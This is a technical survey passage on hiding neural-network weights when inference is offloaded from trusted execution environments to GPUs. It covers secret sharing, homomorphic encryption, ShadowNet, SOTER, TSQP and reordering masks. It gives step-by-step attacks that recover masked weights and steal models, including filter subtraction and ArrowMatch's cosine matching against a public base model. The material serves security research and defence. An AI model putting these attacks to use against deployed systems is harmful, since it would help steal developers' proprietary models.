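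### Splitting the weights between accelerators that do not collude

The argument about computation assumes that only the TEE can safely compute XR. A second accelerator could do it if its operator never shared data with the operator of the first.

The TEE splits W into two matrices that add up to W modulo p, and gives one to each accelerator. With p = 97, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) could become (40, 90) and (15, 60) on one machine and (58, 9) and (85, 41) on the other. For the input (1, 1), the machines return (55, 53) and (46, 50). The TEE adds the two results modulo 97 and gets (4, 6). Each share alone is uniformly random and reveals nothing about W. For the BERT-sized layer, each accelerator does 453 million multiplications and the TEE does about 590,000 additions.

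Ng, Chow and colleagues, in *Goten* (2021), built a system on this principle that hides both the weights and the data, during training as well as inference. It uses three servers with a GPU each, and two of the servers also have a TEE. Here is how it multiplies a weight of 4 by an activation of 6, modulo 97:

1. The third server's GPU draws the random numbers 50 and 20 and sends their product, 30, to both TEEs.
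2. The TEEs know the same two random numbers from shared seeds. They subtract them from the weight and the activation, and give the results, 51 and 83, to their GPUs.
3. The TEEs also split the weight into 10 and 91, and the activation into 70 and 33. The first GPU gets 10 and 70, and the second gets 91 and 33.
4. The first GPU computes 10 × 83 + 51 × 70, which leaves 35. The second computes 91 × 83 + 51 × 33 − 51 × 83, which leaves 56.
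5. The TEEs add 30, 35 and 56, which leaves 24.

The GPUs compute six products for every one that the network needs, and the servers have to exchange data for every linear layer. Even so, Goten was 6.84 times as fast as a TEE alone at training the image network VGG-11. It was 132.64 times as fast as Falcon, which uses three servers and cryptography but no TEE. Ng and colleagues also describe a two-server version with half the throughput. Tramèr and Boneh found that an unprotected GPU was more than 50 times as fast as an enclave, so Goten is probably still several times slower than ordinary GPU training, though the two tests used different networks and hardware.

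The weights stay secret only if no two of the three operators collude, because any two could combine what their machines hold and recover them. Ng and colleagues suggest competing cloud providers or prestigious institutions as operators. The method can't protect a model on a customer's own computer, because a customer with two GPUs can read the memory of both.

### Homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption, the TEE could encrypt W once and keep the key. The accelerator would multiply X by the encrypted matrix and return an encrypted XW. The TEE would only have to decrypt XW, and that work grows with the size of XW instead of the size of the multiplication. This would hide W on a single machine, even from its owner.

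Homomorphic encryption could hide the weights, but the accelerator would then have to compute on encrypted data, which is slow. Tramèr and Boneh compared their system with Gazelle, a cryptographic system from 2018 that uses homomorphic encryption for its linear layers. Gazelle reached at most a thousandth of the throughput of a TEE running the whole network, which made it at least 50,000 times slower than an unprotected GPU. Gazelle encrypts the inputs and leaves the weights readable, but encrypting only the weights requires the same kind of operation, multiplying an encrypted matrix by a plain one.

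Homomorphic methods have improved since 2018, but *TransLinkGuard* (2024) describes them as still orders of magnitude slower than unprotected inference. Saini and colleagues consider them often too slow for language models that must answer quickly.

Much of the published work also protects the user's data instead of the weights. *FHEON* (2025), a framework for building encrypted neural networks, leaves the weights readable on the server. It describes encrypting them as a possible extension but does not implement it. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) treats encrypted weights and encrypted queries as two common settings. Whether the model is encrypted depends on whether its owner is willing to share it with the server.

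*Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (2024) has a server fine-tune a BERT-style model on a client's encrypted data without decrypting it. The server holds the original weights unencrypted, but the weights added by fine-tuning, small low-rank matrices called LoRA weights, exist only in encrypted form. This suits the common case of a private model built on a public one, where only the private part needs hiding. The design made encrypted inference 2.3 times as fast and encrypted fine-tuning 6.94 times as fast, but both remain far slower than the same work on unencrypted data, where the gap is several orders of magnitude.

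### Masks whose structure is hard to detect

Braverman and Newman propose another solution, which needs only one accelerator and ordinary arithmetic. They look for masks that the TEE can multiply by quickly but that nobody else can tell apart from random numbers. They call these trapdoored matrices.

The construction relies on learning parity with noise, a standard assumption in cryptography. Let L be a public random matrix with n rows and fewer columns, n₁. Let r be a secret random vector, and s a vector that is zero except in a few random places. The assumption is that no feasible computation can distinguish Lr + s from a column of uniformly random numbers, even given L. A mask made of such columns is the sum of a low-rank matrix and a sparse one, so the TEE can multiply by it with little computation. If the assumption holds, the mask hides W even from an attacker who has the public base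 model.

The saving in computation grows with the size of the matrix. In the basic version, multiplying one input row by an m × n mask takes about (m + n)n₁ + mnμ multiplications, where μ is the fraction of entries in s that are nonzero. For a 768 × 768 matrix with n₁ = 192, the first term alone is about 295,000, half the number of multiplications for a dense mask. A more complicated version offloads part of this work to the accelerator in masked form. Braverman and Newman prove that the computation it requires grows much more slowly than that of a dense mask, but the proof applies to sufficiently large matrices and gives no minimum size.

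The low-rank part also can't have a very small rank. Braverman and Newman warn that simple attacks work once n₁ × μ, the rank times the fraction of entries that s changes, falls to 1 or below. An attacker can pick a few rows at random, with a good chance of missing every entry that s changed, and solve for r by ordinary elimination. A rank-2 mask combined with a sparse mask on 1% of the entries gives 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, far below 1.

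## Adding random filters to the weights: ShadowNet

ShadowNet masks weights with random numbers and has the accelerator, instead of the TEE, do the extra multiplication the mask requires. Sun, Sun and colleagues proposed the system for image networks on phones in *ShadowNet* (2020), and a revised version appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023.

Phones have little protected memory. On the HiKey 960, the development board that Sun and colleagues used, programs inside the TEE could use only 14 MB, while the weights of the image network AlexNet take up 242 MB. Moving the linear layers out of the TEE removes most of the memory and computing load. In MobileNets, these layers hold about 95% of the parameters and take about 99% of the running time.

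### Masking a convolutional layer

A convolutional layer slides small blocks of weights, called kernels, across an image. The first layer in Sun and colleagues' example has 64 kernels. Each covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, so it has 27 weights. At every position, the layer multiplies a kernel's 27 weights by the 27 numbers beneath them and adds up the results. The sums from one kernel form a 222 × 222 grid called a channel. Each kernel is one column of the weight matrix W.

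For each kernel w, ShadowNet draws a secret number λ and a random filter f of the same shape as the kernel. The accelerator receives

ŵ = λw + f.

Convolution is linear, so the accelerator's result for ŵ is λ times the true result plus the result for f. The TEE recovers the true channel by subtracting and rescaling:

Conv(X, w) = (Conv(X, ŵ) − Conv(X, f)) / λ.

The TEE therefore needs Conv(X, f), and the accelerator computes it. This means that the accelerator must also hold f. A separate random filter for each kernel would double its work, so ShadowNet makes the kernels share a smaller number of filters. A setting called the obfuscation ratio, r, controls how many. A layer with n kernels grows to r × n kernels, and the additional ones are the random filters. Sun and colleagues use r = 1.2, which turns 64 kernels into 76. (Their formula rounds up and would give 77.)

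The preparation takes place once, before the model runs:

1. Draw 12 random filters and 64 secret multipliers λ.
2. Multiply each of the 64 kernels by its λ and add one of the 12 filters, chosen at random. Several kernels may get the same filter, and each filter covers about five kernels on average.
3. Put the 12 filters themselves alongside the 64 masked kernels.
4. Shuffle all 76 into a secret order and give them to the accelerator.

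The TEE keeps the order, the multipliers and a table of which filter belongs to which kernel.

For example, take three kernels of two weights each, (1, 3), (2, 4) and (5, 2), with the multipliers 2, 5 and 3. The first two kernels share the filter (50, −30), and the third gets (−70, 40). The masked kernels are then (52, −24), (60, −10) and (−55, 46). After shuffling, the accelerator might hold

(60, −10), (−70, 40), (52, −24), (50, −30), (−55, 46).

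For the input (1, 1), it returns 50, −30, 28, 20 and −9. The TEE has a record that the fourth number is the first filter's result, so it computes (28 − 20) / 2 = 4 and (50 − 20) / 5 = 6. It subtracts the second filter's result from the last number and gets (−9 + 30) / 3 = 7. The true outputs are 4, 6 and 7.

In the layer with 64 kernels, the original convolution takes about 85 million multiplications, and the 12 random filters add another 16 million on the accelerator. The TEE does one subtraction and one rescaling for each of the layer's 3.2 million outputs.

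ShadowNet treats fully connected layers, in which every input affects every output, as convolutions with 1×1 kernels, so the same masking applies to them.

### Depthwise layers get a weaker mask

MobileNets also uses depthwise convolutions, in which each kernel processes only one input channel. Shared random filters don't work here, because the result of a filter on channel 1 can't be used to correct channel 2. ShadowNet instead multiplies each kernel by its λ, divides the matching input channel by the same λ, and shuffles the kernels and channels into the same secret order. The multipliers cancel in the result, and the TEE only has to restore the order.

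These kernels carry no added noise. The accelerator receives them rescaled and reordered, but the ratios between the weights within each kernel are unchanged, so an attacker can match those ratios to a public model. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this in their security analysis, where they count only reorderings and rescalings of the exposed kernels as possible originals.

### Masking the inputs too

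An attacker who sees a layer's true inputs and outputs can solve for its weights, so ShadowNet also masks the activations before each convolution, as Slalom does. The network's first input and final output stay unmasked because the device's owner already knows them.

An earlier version of the design reused one stored mask and multiplied it by a new random number for each inference. Sun and colleagues calculated that an attacker who watched three inferences would have enough equations to solve for all of the about 6.3 million unknowns in their example layer, though they considered this hard to do precisely in practice. The final version uses a fresh mask for every layer and every inference.

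### Speed on a phone processor

Sun and colleagues tested four image networks on the HiKey 960, with r = 1.2. Protecting each network added the following delays per image.

| Network | Added time, CPU only | Change when the GPU ran the linear layers | Masks and other data for the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNets | 284 ms (183%) | 38 ms faster | 37 MB |
| ResNet-44 | 51 ms (221%) | 9 ms slower | 3.3 MB |
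| MiniVGG | 48 ms (178%) | 10 ms faster | 2 MB |
| AlexNet | 137 ms (61%) | 32 ms faster | 5 MB |

Even with the GPU, every protected network ran slower than its unprotected version on the CPU. The board's GPU is only about twice as fast as its CPU, and ShadowNet has to switch between the GPU and the TEE at every layer. ResNet-44 needs 44 switches, which took more time than the GPU saved. Sun and colleagues expected better results from faster accelerators and more efficient switching.

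Most of the delay in MobileNets came from loading new input masks, which took about 200 of the 284 milliseconds. These times exclude computing the masks, which ShadowNet does beforehand. The first version of the code inside the TEE took 1,500 milliseconds for MobileNets. Using a hardware instruction for square roots cut this to 300, and further changes cut it to 81.

Masking had little effect on the models' answers. The protected MobileNets gave the same top answer as the originals on 99.02% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, and the protected ResNet-44 did so on 99.56% of 10,000 smaller images. Raising r from 1 to 2 in MobileNets barely changed accuracy, while model size and running time grew in proportion.

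### Subtracting one kernel from another

Zhang and colleagues broke ShadowNet in their 2023 study of partial TEE designs. Their attack works because the accelerator holds all the random filters along with the kernels they mask. An attacker who subtracts the right filter from a masked kernel removes all the noise, and a layer of 76 kernels has only 2,850 pairs to try.

A successful subtraction is easy to recognise because the noise is much larger than the weights. In the first layer of the image network ResNet18, adding the filters made the variance of the numbers at least a hundred times as large. Zhang and colleagues subtracted every pair of kernels and checked whether the variance of the difference fell below 0.01:

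- A masked kernel minus its own filter leaves the true weights, which have a small variance.
- Two masked kernels with the same filter leave the difference between two true kernels, which is also small.
- Every other pair still contains noise from at least one filter, so the variance stays large.

The attacker keeps the small differences and discards the ones that come from two true kernels. This gives him the weights of every kernel, but in a shuffled order. He restores the order by putting each recovered kernel in the position of the closest kernel in the same layer of the public base model. Fine-tuning changes each kernel so little that more than 95% of the positions were correct. He then trains the rebuilt network on the few labelled examples he can get from the victim.

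Zhang and colleagues ran the attack on five networks (AlexNet, ResNet18, ResNet34, VGG16 and VGG19), each fine-tuned on four image datasets. Three contain everyday objects and animals, and the fourth, UTKFace, contains faces that the network classifies by race. These are the surrogate's accuracies in six of the 20 cases.

| Network and dataset | Black-box baseline | Attack on ShadowNet | Unmasked weights |
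|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 24.38% | 83.57% | 83.72% |
| AlexNet, STL-10 | 15.26% | 35.98% | 76.55% |
| AlexNet, UTKFace | 48.62% | 73.93% | 90.01% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 15.41% | 78.51% | 81.63% |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-100 | 17.22% | 81.34% | 80.85% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 14.62% | 90.67% | 92.95% |

In 18 of the 20 cases, the surrogate came within five percentage points of the accuracy an attacker gets from unmasked weights, and it gave the same answer as the victim on 89.5% to 100% of test images. The two exceptions were AlexNet on STL-10 and on UTKFace, where the attack still did far better than the black-box baseline.

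For AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16, the surrogates were on average 4.28 times as accurate as the black-box baseline. Unmasked weights gave the same average, so ShadowNet's masks made almost no difference to this attacker.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the attack could reveal if a given image had been in the victim's training set. Random guessing would be right half the time. For AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100, an attacker using ShadowNet's masked weights was right 81.23% of the time, compared with 78.32% using the unmasked weights.

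### What the security analysis assumed

Sun and colleagues wanted an attacker to learn only what querying the model would reveal, plus some facts about its architecture. They knew that the accelerator would hold the random filters, and they relied on the shuffling to stop an attacker from telling the filters apart from the masked kernels. Individually, the two do look alike, since both are mostly noise, but the shuffling does not hide which kernels cancel each other's noise.

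The proof uses a "feasible set" of every original layer that could have produced the 76 kernels in the accelerator's memory. To build one member of the set, you guess which 12 kernels are the filters, put the other 64 in some order, subtract one of the 12 from each, and multiply each result by any number. According to the theorem, given everything the accelerator has access to, all members of the set are equally likely to be the true layer.

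That holds only if the attacker has no prior reason to think some weights are more likely than others. In practice, the attacker knows that trained weights are small and that a fine-tuned kernel resembles the public one. The true layer therefore looks like the public model, unlike most members of the feasible set, which look like noise.

The attacker also doesn't have to search the whole feasible set. Every true kernel is a multiple of the difference between some pair of the 76 kernels, so he can test the 2,850 pairs separately, even though there are more than 10¹⁷¹ ways to choose the filters, the order and the pairings, before counting the multipliers. If each kernel had its own secret filter that the accelerator never saw, any 27 numbers could be the true kernel, and the attacker would have no pairs to test.

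Raising the obfuscation ratio doesn't help much either. A higher ratio does enlarge the feasible set, as Sun and colleagues note. But with r = 2, the layer would have 128 kernels and the accelerator would do twice the work of the unprotected layer, while the attacker would have only 8,128 pairs to test.

From the theorem, Sun and colleagues conjecture that stealing a model protected by ShadowNet takes about as many queries as stealing one that the attacker can only query. To support this, they estimate how hard it would be to train a copy on top of the masked weights. In their example, the attacker freezes the 76 masked kernels and trains a new layer to combine their outputs into 64 channels. That layer and the normalisation after it have 5,120 numbers to learn, compared with 1,984 in the original layer and its normalisation. They conclude that the masked weights give the attacker no advantage.

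This estimate assumes that the attacker ignores how ShadowNet works. Each of the 64 output channels depends on only two of the 76 kernels, so the attacker needs to find 64 pairs and 64 multipliers rather than thousands of unrelated numbers. The estimate also makes the weights look safe when they are barely masked. With r = 1, ShadowNet adds no random filters, yet the count is still 4,480, more than twice that of the original.

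The proof rules out solving for the weights from a layer's inputs and outputs, as long as the input masks are fresh. But Zhang and colleagues removed the random filters without using any activations. They needed only the masked weights, plus a public model to recover the order of the filters.

### Whether the secret multipliers would stop the attack

Zhang and colleagues describe ShadowNet without the multipliers, so a masked kernel is w + f. Their results therefore don't directly measure the final design, which also multiplies each kernel by λ, but the multipliers probably don't prevent the attack.

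The final design draws the multipliers and the random filters from the same range, between −t and t, where t is a large secret number. The weights have a variance below 0.01, so their typical size is under 0.1. A kernel multiplied by its multiplier λ is therefore usually less than a tenth the size of a random filter, and the attacker can still tell the two apart. He would no longer know the threshold in advance, but he could find one by looking for a gap between the small and large differences.

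In the example with three kernels, the attacker can compute ten differences between pairs of the five vectors. Four of them, such as (60, −10) − (50, −30) = (10, 20), contain no number larger than 20, while the other six each contain a number over 100. The attacker can therefore sort the vectors into two groups, each with its own filter. Subtracting (50, −30) from the other two vectors in its group leaves (10, 20) and (2, 6), which are 5 and 2 times two of the original kernels.

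An attacker with the public model could also skip the variance test and compare all 2,850 differences with the 64 public kernels, ignoring length. This takes about 5 million multiplications, far fewer than running one image through the layer requires. He could then scale each recovered kernel to the length of its public counterpart and correct any errors with his labelled examples.

Whole-number arithmetic modulo a prime would make the variance test useless, because λw would wrap around and look random. The security proof assumes such arithmetic, although the design describes λ and f as real numbers. Even with modular arithmetic, an attacker could try every possible λ for every pair. With Slalom's prime of about 16.8 million, that makes 48 billion combinations, which is feasible on one graphics card. The attacker would recognize the right combination because it would make all 27 numbers small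 at once. This step does not require a public model.

### Keeping the filters inside the TEE

Zhang and colleagues' system, TEESlice, keeps all the private weights in the TEE. A smaller change to ShadowNet would be to keep only the random filters there.

The TEE would then compute Conv(X, f) for the 12 filters. In the example layer this takes 16 million multiplications, 19% of the work of the original layer. That is a heavy load for a phone's TEE, but much less work than using a separate filter for every kernel. The attacker could no longer subtract a filter directly.

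He could still subtract two masked kernels that share a random filter, which cancels the filter and leaves λ₁w₁ − λ₂w₂, a mixture of two true kernels. The public layer has only 2,016 pairs of kernels, so he could search for the pair that best reproduces the mixture. He would then learn which two kernels he has and roughly how each was scaled.

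## Scaling and reordering the weights

ShadowNet hides its kernels mainly by adding random filters to them, but it also multiplies each kernel by a secret number and shuffles the kernels. Several other systems only scale or shuffle their weights.

### One secret number for each operator

*Soter* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for running a developer's private model on a customer's device. The system treats a network as a sequence of operators, such as convolutions, matrix multiplications and ReLUs. For each linear operator, it draws one secret random number, µ, and multiplies every weight by it. The GPU receives µW and returns µXW for an input X, and the TEE divides by µ to recover XW.

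Multiplying the input of ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The same is true of pooling, which replaces a small block of activations with its largest value or its mean. The GPU can therefore run a convolution, a ReLU and another convolution in a row, and the TEE divides the final result by the product of the two secret numbers. This lets SOTER avoid some of the transfers that Slalom and ShadowNet make to the TEE after every linear layer.

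SOTER sends only some operators to the GPU. By default, each operator that passes a scaling factor through to its output has an 80% chance of being sent. All other operators, including the first two of every network, run inside the enclave.

SOTER multiplies the activations that leave the enclave by another secret number instead of adding random noise. Shen and colleagues explain the need for this second number using an enclave that runs only a ReLU. The GPU returns µ₁XW, and the enclave divides by µ₁ and applies the ReLU. If the enclave sent the result back unscaled, an attacker would see each positive number both with and without the factor µ₁ and could find µ₁ by division. When the enclave multiplies its output by µ₂, the same division reveals only the ratio of µ₂ to µ₁.

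Shen and colleagues tested six networks on a server with SGX and an NVIDIA 2080 Ti GPU. SOTER was 1.21 to 4.29 times as fast as MLCapsule, a system that keeps the whole network in the enclave. The operators that stayed in the enclave still took most of the time. One transformer inference took 760 milliseconds, including 440 for computation in the enclave, 205 for computation on the GPU, 74 for checking the GPU's results and 42 for moving data.

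### What SOTER leaves exposed

SOTER exposes all 589,824 weights of a BERT-sized matrix W, scaled by a single secret number µ, so the ratio between any two weights stays the same. SOTER regularly replaces µ, but this doesn't help because each new masked matrix is another multiple of the same W.

Shen and colleagues claim semantic security for this mask, which means that an attacker with limited computing power can't learn anything significant about the weights from their masked form. Cryptographers test such a claim with a game in which the attacker names two matrices, the TEE masks one of them, and the attacker has to tell which one it was. The attacker can win against SOTER by comparing the ratio of two entries in the masked matrix with the same ratio in each original, unless one original is a multiple of the other. Even if the attacker can't work out µ, as the paper's security analysis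 argues, the masked matrix still reveals the ratios between the entries of W.

An attacker often doesn't need the scaling factor µ. If a network consists only of weight matrices and ReLUs, copying the masked matrices unchanged gives a network whose final scores are all multiplied by the same positive factor. The highest score stays the highest, so the copy gives the same label as the original for every input. Networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, need the right relative scale between layers. The attacker can fit these few scales from the activations that pass between the GPU and the enclave, because the activations are disguised only by scaling.

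The operators inside the enclave are better protected, but the recorded activations can expose them too. If the enclave runs a single matrix multiplication between two visits to the GPU, the attacker sees its input and output, each multiplied by an unknown number. With enough independent rows, the attacker can solve for the hidden matrix, just as with plain activations, and the answer is again wrong only by a constant factor. Several hidden operators in a row, with nonlinear steps between them, would be much harder to solve for. SOTER picks the hidden operators at random, so a network would probably contain both single hidden operators and runs of several.

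Shen and colleagues tested model stealing on the image network VGG19 and a translation transformer, using synthetic queries that amounted to 10% of the training data. The attacker's surrogate model did about as badly as when the whole model ran in the enclave, whatever share of the operators SOTER sent to the GPU. But the attacker had no public base model and started all the weights he didn't know from small random numbers. He apparently treated the masked weights as unknown instead of as the true weights times a constant.

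### Scaling as a by-product of quantisation

TSQP (2025) is a system for quantised networks, which store each weight as a small whole number to save memory. An 8-bit format holds whole numbers from −128 to 127. With a scale s of 0.01, the weight 0.73 is stored as 73, and the computer multiplies by 0.01 to recover it. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a paper on protecting language models on phones, reports that TSQP's developers found earlier masking schemes incompatible with quantisation. Multiplying by or adding random decimals would turn the small whole numbers back into long decimals.

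TSQP uses the quantised storage format as the mask. The GPU holds the whole numbers and the TEE keeps the scale, s. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for TSQP in which s is a single number, so the exposed matrix again differs from the true one by a constant factor. Many quantised formats use a separate scale for each column, and keeping those secret would hide 768 numbers in a BERT-sized matrix instead of one. ShadowNet similarly uses a secret multiplier for each kernel.

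In TSQP, the developer also adds a penalty to the training objective to push the private weights away from those of the public base model, so that the base model is less useful to an attacker.

The scaling takes the TEE very little time. Wang and colleagues timed TSQP on a desktop computer with SGX and an NVIDIA GTX 1080. The image transformer ViT-Base took 229.7 milliseconds per input with TSQP, compared with 227.4 for Slalom, which leaves the weights unmasked, and 778.0 for the whole model inside the enclave. GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, took 4.4 seconds with TSQP and 23.3 seconds in the enclave. Moving data takes much longer than unmasking it. *Amulet* (2025) describes a system that keeps the nonlinear steps on the GPU and reports that it was two to three times as fast as TSQP, which has to send their inputs to the TEE.

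### Secret orders

A permutation changes the order of W's columns but not their contents. If W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the GPU can hold it with its columns swapped, as (2, 1) and (4, 3). For the input (1, 1), the GPU then returns (6, 4), and the TEE swaps the two numbers back to get (4, 6).

TransLinkGuard and KV-Shield mask weights by putting them in a secret order. CoreGuard uses one secret order for all layers, and Tempo combines a secret order with scaling. Wang and colleagues describe all four, along with SOTER, TSQP and ShadowNet, as lightweight schemes.

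A permutation leaves every weight visible at full precision and hides only the position of each column. A copy that keeps the shuffled order won't work properly, because the next layer multiplies each activation by weights meant for another. An attacker can't try every order, since 768 columns have about 10^1,884 of them, but he doesn't have to if he can recognise the columns one by one.

### Neither mask changes a column's direction

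A column of numbers is an arrow in space, with a length and a direction. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two columns x and y:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|).

The cosine similarity of two columns x and y is x · y / (|x| |y|), where x · y is the sum of the products of matching entries and |x| is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is 1 for columns that point the same way and 0 for columns at right angles. Multiplying x by a positive number multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, so the similarity stays the same. Multiplying x by a negative number only flips the sign, which the attacker can ignore. Moving x to another position in the matrix does not change the similarity.

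Suppose a public model has weight columns a = (1, 0, 2) and b = (0, 3, 1), and fine-tuning changes them to a′ = (1.1, 0.1, 1.9) and b′ = (0.1, 2.9, 1.2). The TEE multiplies a′ by 0.5 and b′ by 4, then swaps their order. The attacker sees (0.4, 11.6, 4.8) and (0.55, 0.05, 0.95), and compares each with both public columns.

| Public column | Similarity to (0.4, 11.6, 4.8) | Similarity to (0.55, 0.05, 0.95) |
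|---|---|---|
| a = (1, 0, 2) | 0.356 | 0.997 |
| b = (0, 3, 1) | 0.997 | 0.317 |

The exposed columns are therefore versions of b and a, in that order. The attacker then scales each one to the length of its public counterpart, which gives (0.101, 2.921, 1.208) for b′ and (1.119, 0.102, 1.933) for a′. These are 0.7% and 1.7% too long, but the proportions within each column are exactly right because they come from the private weights.

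In real networks the gap between right and wrong matches is wider. Wang and colleagues measured cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity, for three models fine-tuned on four datasets. A fine-tuned column was on average 0.0006 from the public column it came from, or about 2 degrees. The next closest public column was 0.80 away, or about 78 degrees, and a randomly chosen one was almost at a right angle.

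The search takes little computation. Comparing every exposed column of a BERT-sized matrix with every public column takes as many multiplications as running the layer once on a 768-token text.

### The attack in the GroupCover paper

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported in *GroupCover* that a weakness they call "fragility of randomness" allows an attacker to recover about 97% of the secret model. They proposed a replacement that mixes groups of weight columns with one another.

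The 97% is their headline figure for existing TEE-based masking schemes as a group, not for any one system. The group probably includes SOTER and ShadowNet, because Wang and colleagues took the scaling settings they used for SOTER, ShadowNet and Tempo from this paper and the earlier one by Zhang, Gong and colleagues.

Scaling and reordering certainly use little randomness. A secret order of 768 columns contains only about 6,260 random bits.

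*LoRO*, by Xiong, Sun and colleagues, also reports a statistical weakness in existing schemes and exploits it with an attack called Model Stealing Attack with Prior. Four of TSQP's five authors co-wrote *LoRO*.

### ArrowMatch

Wang and colleagues turned the comparison of directions into a full attack, ArrowMatch. The attacker needs the public base model, the masked weights from the GPU's memory and a small set of labelled examples.

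1. For each exposed column, he finds the public column in the same layer with the smallest cosine distance, and moves the exposed column to that position.
2. He multiplies each column by the length of its public counterpart divided by its own length.
3. He repeats this for every layer, which gives him a complete starting model.
4. He trains that model briefly on his labelled examples, mainly to correct the lengths.

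Wang and colleagues tested the attack on BERT-Base, GPT2-Base, GPT2-XL and ViT-Base, using three image datasets and four text datasets. They tested 12 pairings of model and task, each under five protection schemes. Step 1 put at least 99.98% of the columns in the right position in every pairing for which they report the figure, and 100% for the two smaller text models. After training, the column lengths matched the victim's to between 98.19% and 99.99%.

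These are the surrogates' accuracies in four of the 12 pairings, with the average of all 12 relative to the black-box baseline.

| Model and task | Black-box baseline | SOTER | TSQP | TransLinkGuard | Tempo | Unmasked weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, Food101 (photographs of dishes) | 36.25% | 83.38% | 81.83% | 85.56% | 84.78% | 91.49% |
| BERT-Base, MNLI | 56.48% | 83.16% | 82.73% | 83.58% | 83.48% | 83.91% |
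| GPT2-Base, MNLI | 42.64% | 79.93% | 73.29% | 81.15% | 81.07% | 81.15% |
| GPT2-XL, SST-2 | 66.97% | 94.72% | 95.18% | 94.95% | 94.95% | 94.95% |
| Average of all 12, relative to baseline | 1.00 | 1.68 | 1.64 | 1.68 | 1.68 | 1.70 |

ShadowNet, the fifth scheme, averaged 1.67. In 53 of the 60 combinations of scheme and pairing, the surrogate came within five percentage points of the accuracy from unmasked weights. Five of the seven exceptions were on Food101, and the other two were TSQP on CIFAR-100 and TSQP on MNLI with GPT2-Base.

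SOTER's hidden operators made little difference. Wang and colleagues kept 20% of the weights in the TEE, as SOTER's design specifies, and the surrogates were still 1.68 times as accurate as the baseline. On the image tasks, SOTER did better than reordering by up to about two points, but its enclave must also do much more computation.

As in Zhou and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning the masked weights directly gave surrogates worse than the black-box baseline. They averaged 0.62 to 0.68 times the baseline's accuracy, so nearly all of ArrowMatch's success comes from the matching step.

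ArrowMatch fell furthest short on Food101, where it was also least accurate at recovering column lengths. Against TransLinkGuard, the step that adjusts lengths may weaken the attack. Pure reordering doesn't change column lengths, so the exposed columns already have the right lengths, but the attack as described replaces them with estimates from the public model. An attacker who recognised the scheme could skip that step and start with almost the exact weights.

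Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on three models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small low-rank addition (here of rank 16) to the public weights. The surrogates were 1.66 to 1.70 times as accurate as the baseline, compared with 1.75 times for the unmasked weights.

The attack doesn't need much equipment. Wang and colleagues published their code with expected running times on two NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation cards. The attack scripts for all four models are expected to take about seven hours in total, and fine-tuning the victim models about 30 hours.

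All the test tasks were classification, and the largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, so the accuracy figures don't show how well a stolen chatbot would write. But the matching step depends only on the weights, so there is no obvious reason it would fail on a model that generates text.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a lightweight mask has to change each column's direction as well as its scale and position. Their scheme, ArrowCloak, changes the direction by adding a multiple of one secret vector to every column.

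### Models without a public base

ArrowMatch needs a public model to compare with, so Wang and colleagues write that the lightweight schemes "may also be viable" when the attacker has no such model, for example because the developer trained the private one from scratch. They tested only victims fine-tuned from public models, so this remains a conjecture, and it is more plausible for some of the masks than for others.

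Even when the attacker has no public model to start from, scaling each weight matrix by a single number gives very little protection. A network with 50 weight matrices has only 50 unknown factors, and in a plain chain of matrices and ReLUs the attacker doesn't need any of them. SOTER protects the model mainly through the operators it keeps in the enclave. The attacker has no good first guess for their weights, so he has to train them from scratch or solve for them from recorded activations.

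Scaling each column by its own secret factor leaves the attacker more to find. The weight matrices in BERT-Base's 12 blocks have about 83,000 columns and 85 million weights, so the attacker would have to fit about one factor for every thousand weights. A few hundred labelled sentences would not determine the factors exactly, but they might be enough for a useful copy, because the weights within each column are already in the right proportions.

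Activations can also reveal the scaling factors. If the GPU returns a scaled product and then receives the unmasked ReLU output for the same numbers, an attacker can divide one by the other to recover each column's factor. This attack requires no public model. Shen and colleagues blocked it with their second secret number, but schemes that hide activations under fresh one-time masks protect against it more thoroughly.

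Reordering probably benefits most when there is no public base model. The attacker has every weight but doesn't know which column belongs where, and labelled examples help little in searching 10^1,884 possible orders. The order then stays secret only if the activations don't leak it, and Saini and colleagues recovered an order from activations without any public model.

A failed mask would also do more harm to a developer who trains from scratch. The black-box baseline is high in these tests partly because the attacker starts from the same public model as the developer. Without that model, he would have to start from an unrelated one or from random weights, so his baseline would be lower and the exposed weights would help him more.

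### Models that have moved far from their base

The attack also assumes that fine-tuning leaves the weights close to the public ones. It did in Wang and colleagues' tests, but their training was mild, with three passes over the data for the smaller text models and ten for the image model. The average cosine distance between a fine-tuned column and its public counterpart was 0.0002 for GPT2-Base, 0.0003 for ViT-Base and 0.0013 for BERT-Base. Even for BERT-Base, ArrowMatch put all of the columns in the right positions.

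The measured angles show roughly how far a column would have to move to defeat the matching. A typical column ended about 2 degrees from its own public original and 78 degrees from the next closest one. It would have to turn about 38 degrees toward that other column to be mistaken for it, nearly 20 times as far as it moved. These are averages, and some layers may contain pairs of columns that are much more alike. Turning in another direction would confuse the attacker less, because the column would move away from its original without getting closer to any particular other public column.

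TSQP tests this assumption directly, because it trains the private weights to differ from the public ones. Wang and colleagues searched for the penalty settings that gave the most protection while keeping the model accurate enough. The penalty made the clearest difference on MNLI with GPT2-Base, where the surrogate reached 73.29%, compared with 81.15% for the unmasked weights. It made no difference on GPT2-XL. Averaged over the 12 pairings, the surrogates were still 1.64 times as accurate as the baseline. Wang and colleagues explain that a strong penalty ruins the private model, which needs the general knowledge in the public weights to do its task well.

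That explanation fits a developer with a modest private dataset. A developer who continues training for weeks on a very large private dataset could move the weights much further and let the model relearn what it lost, but none of these experiments covers that case.

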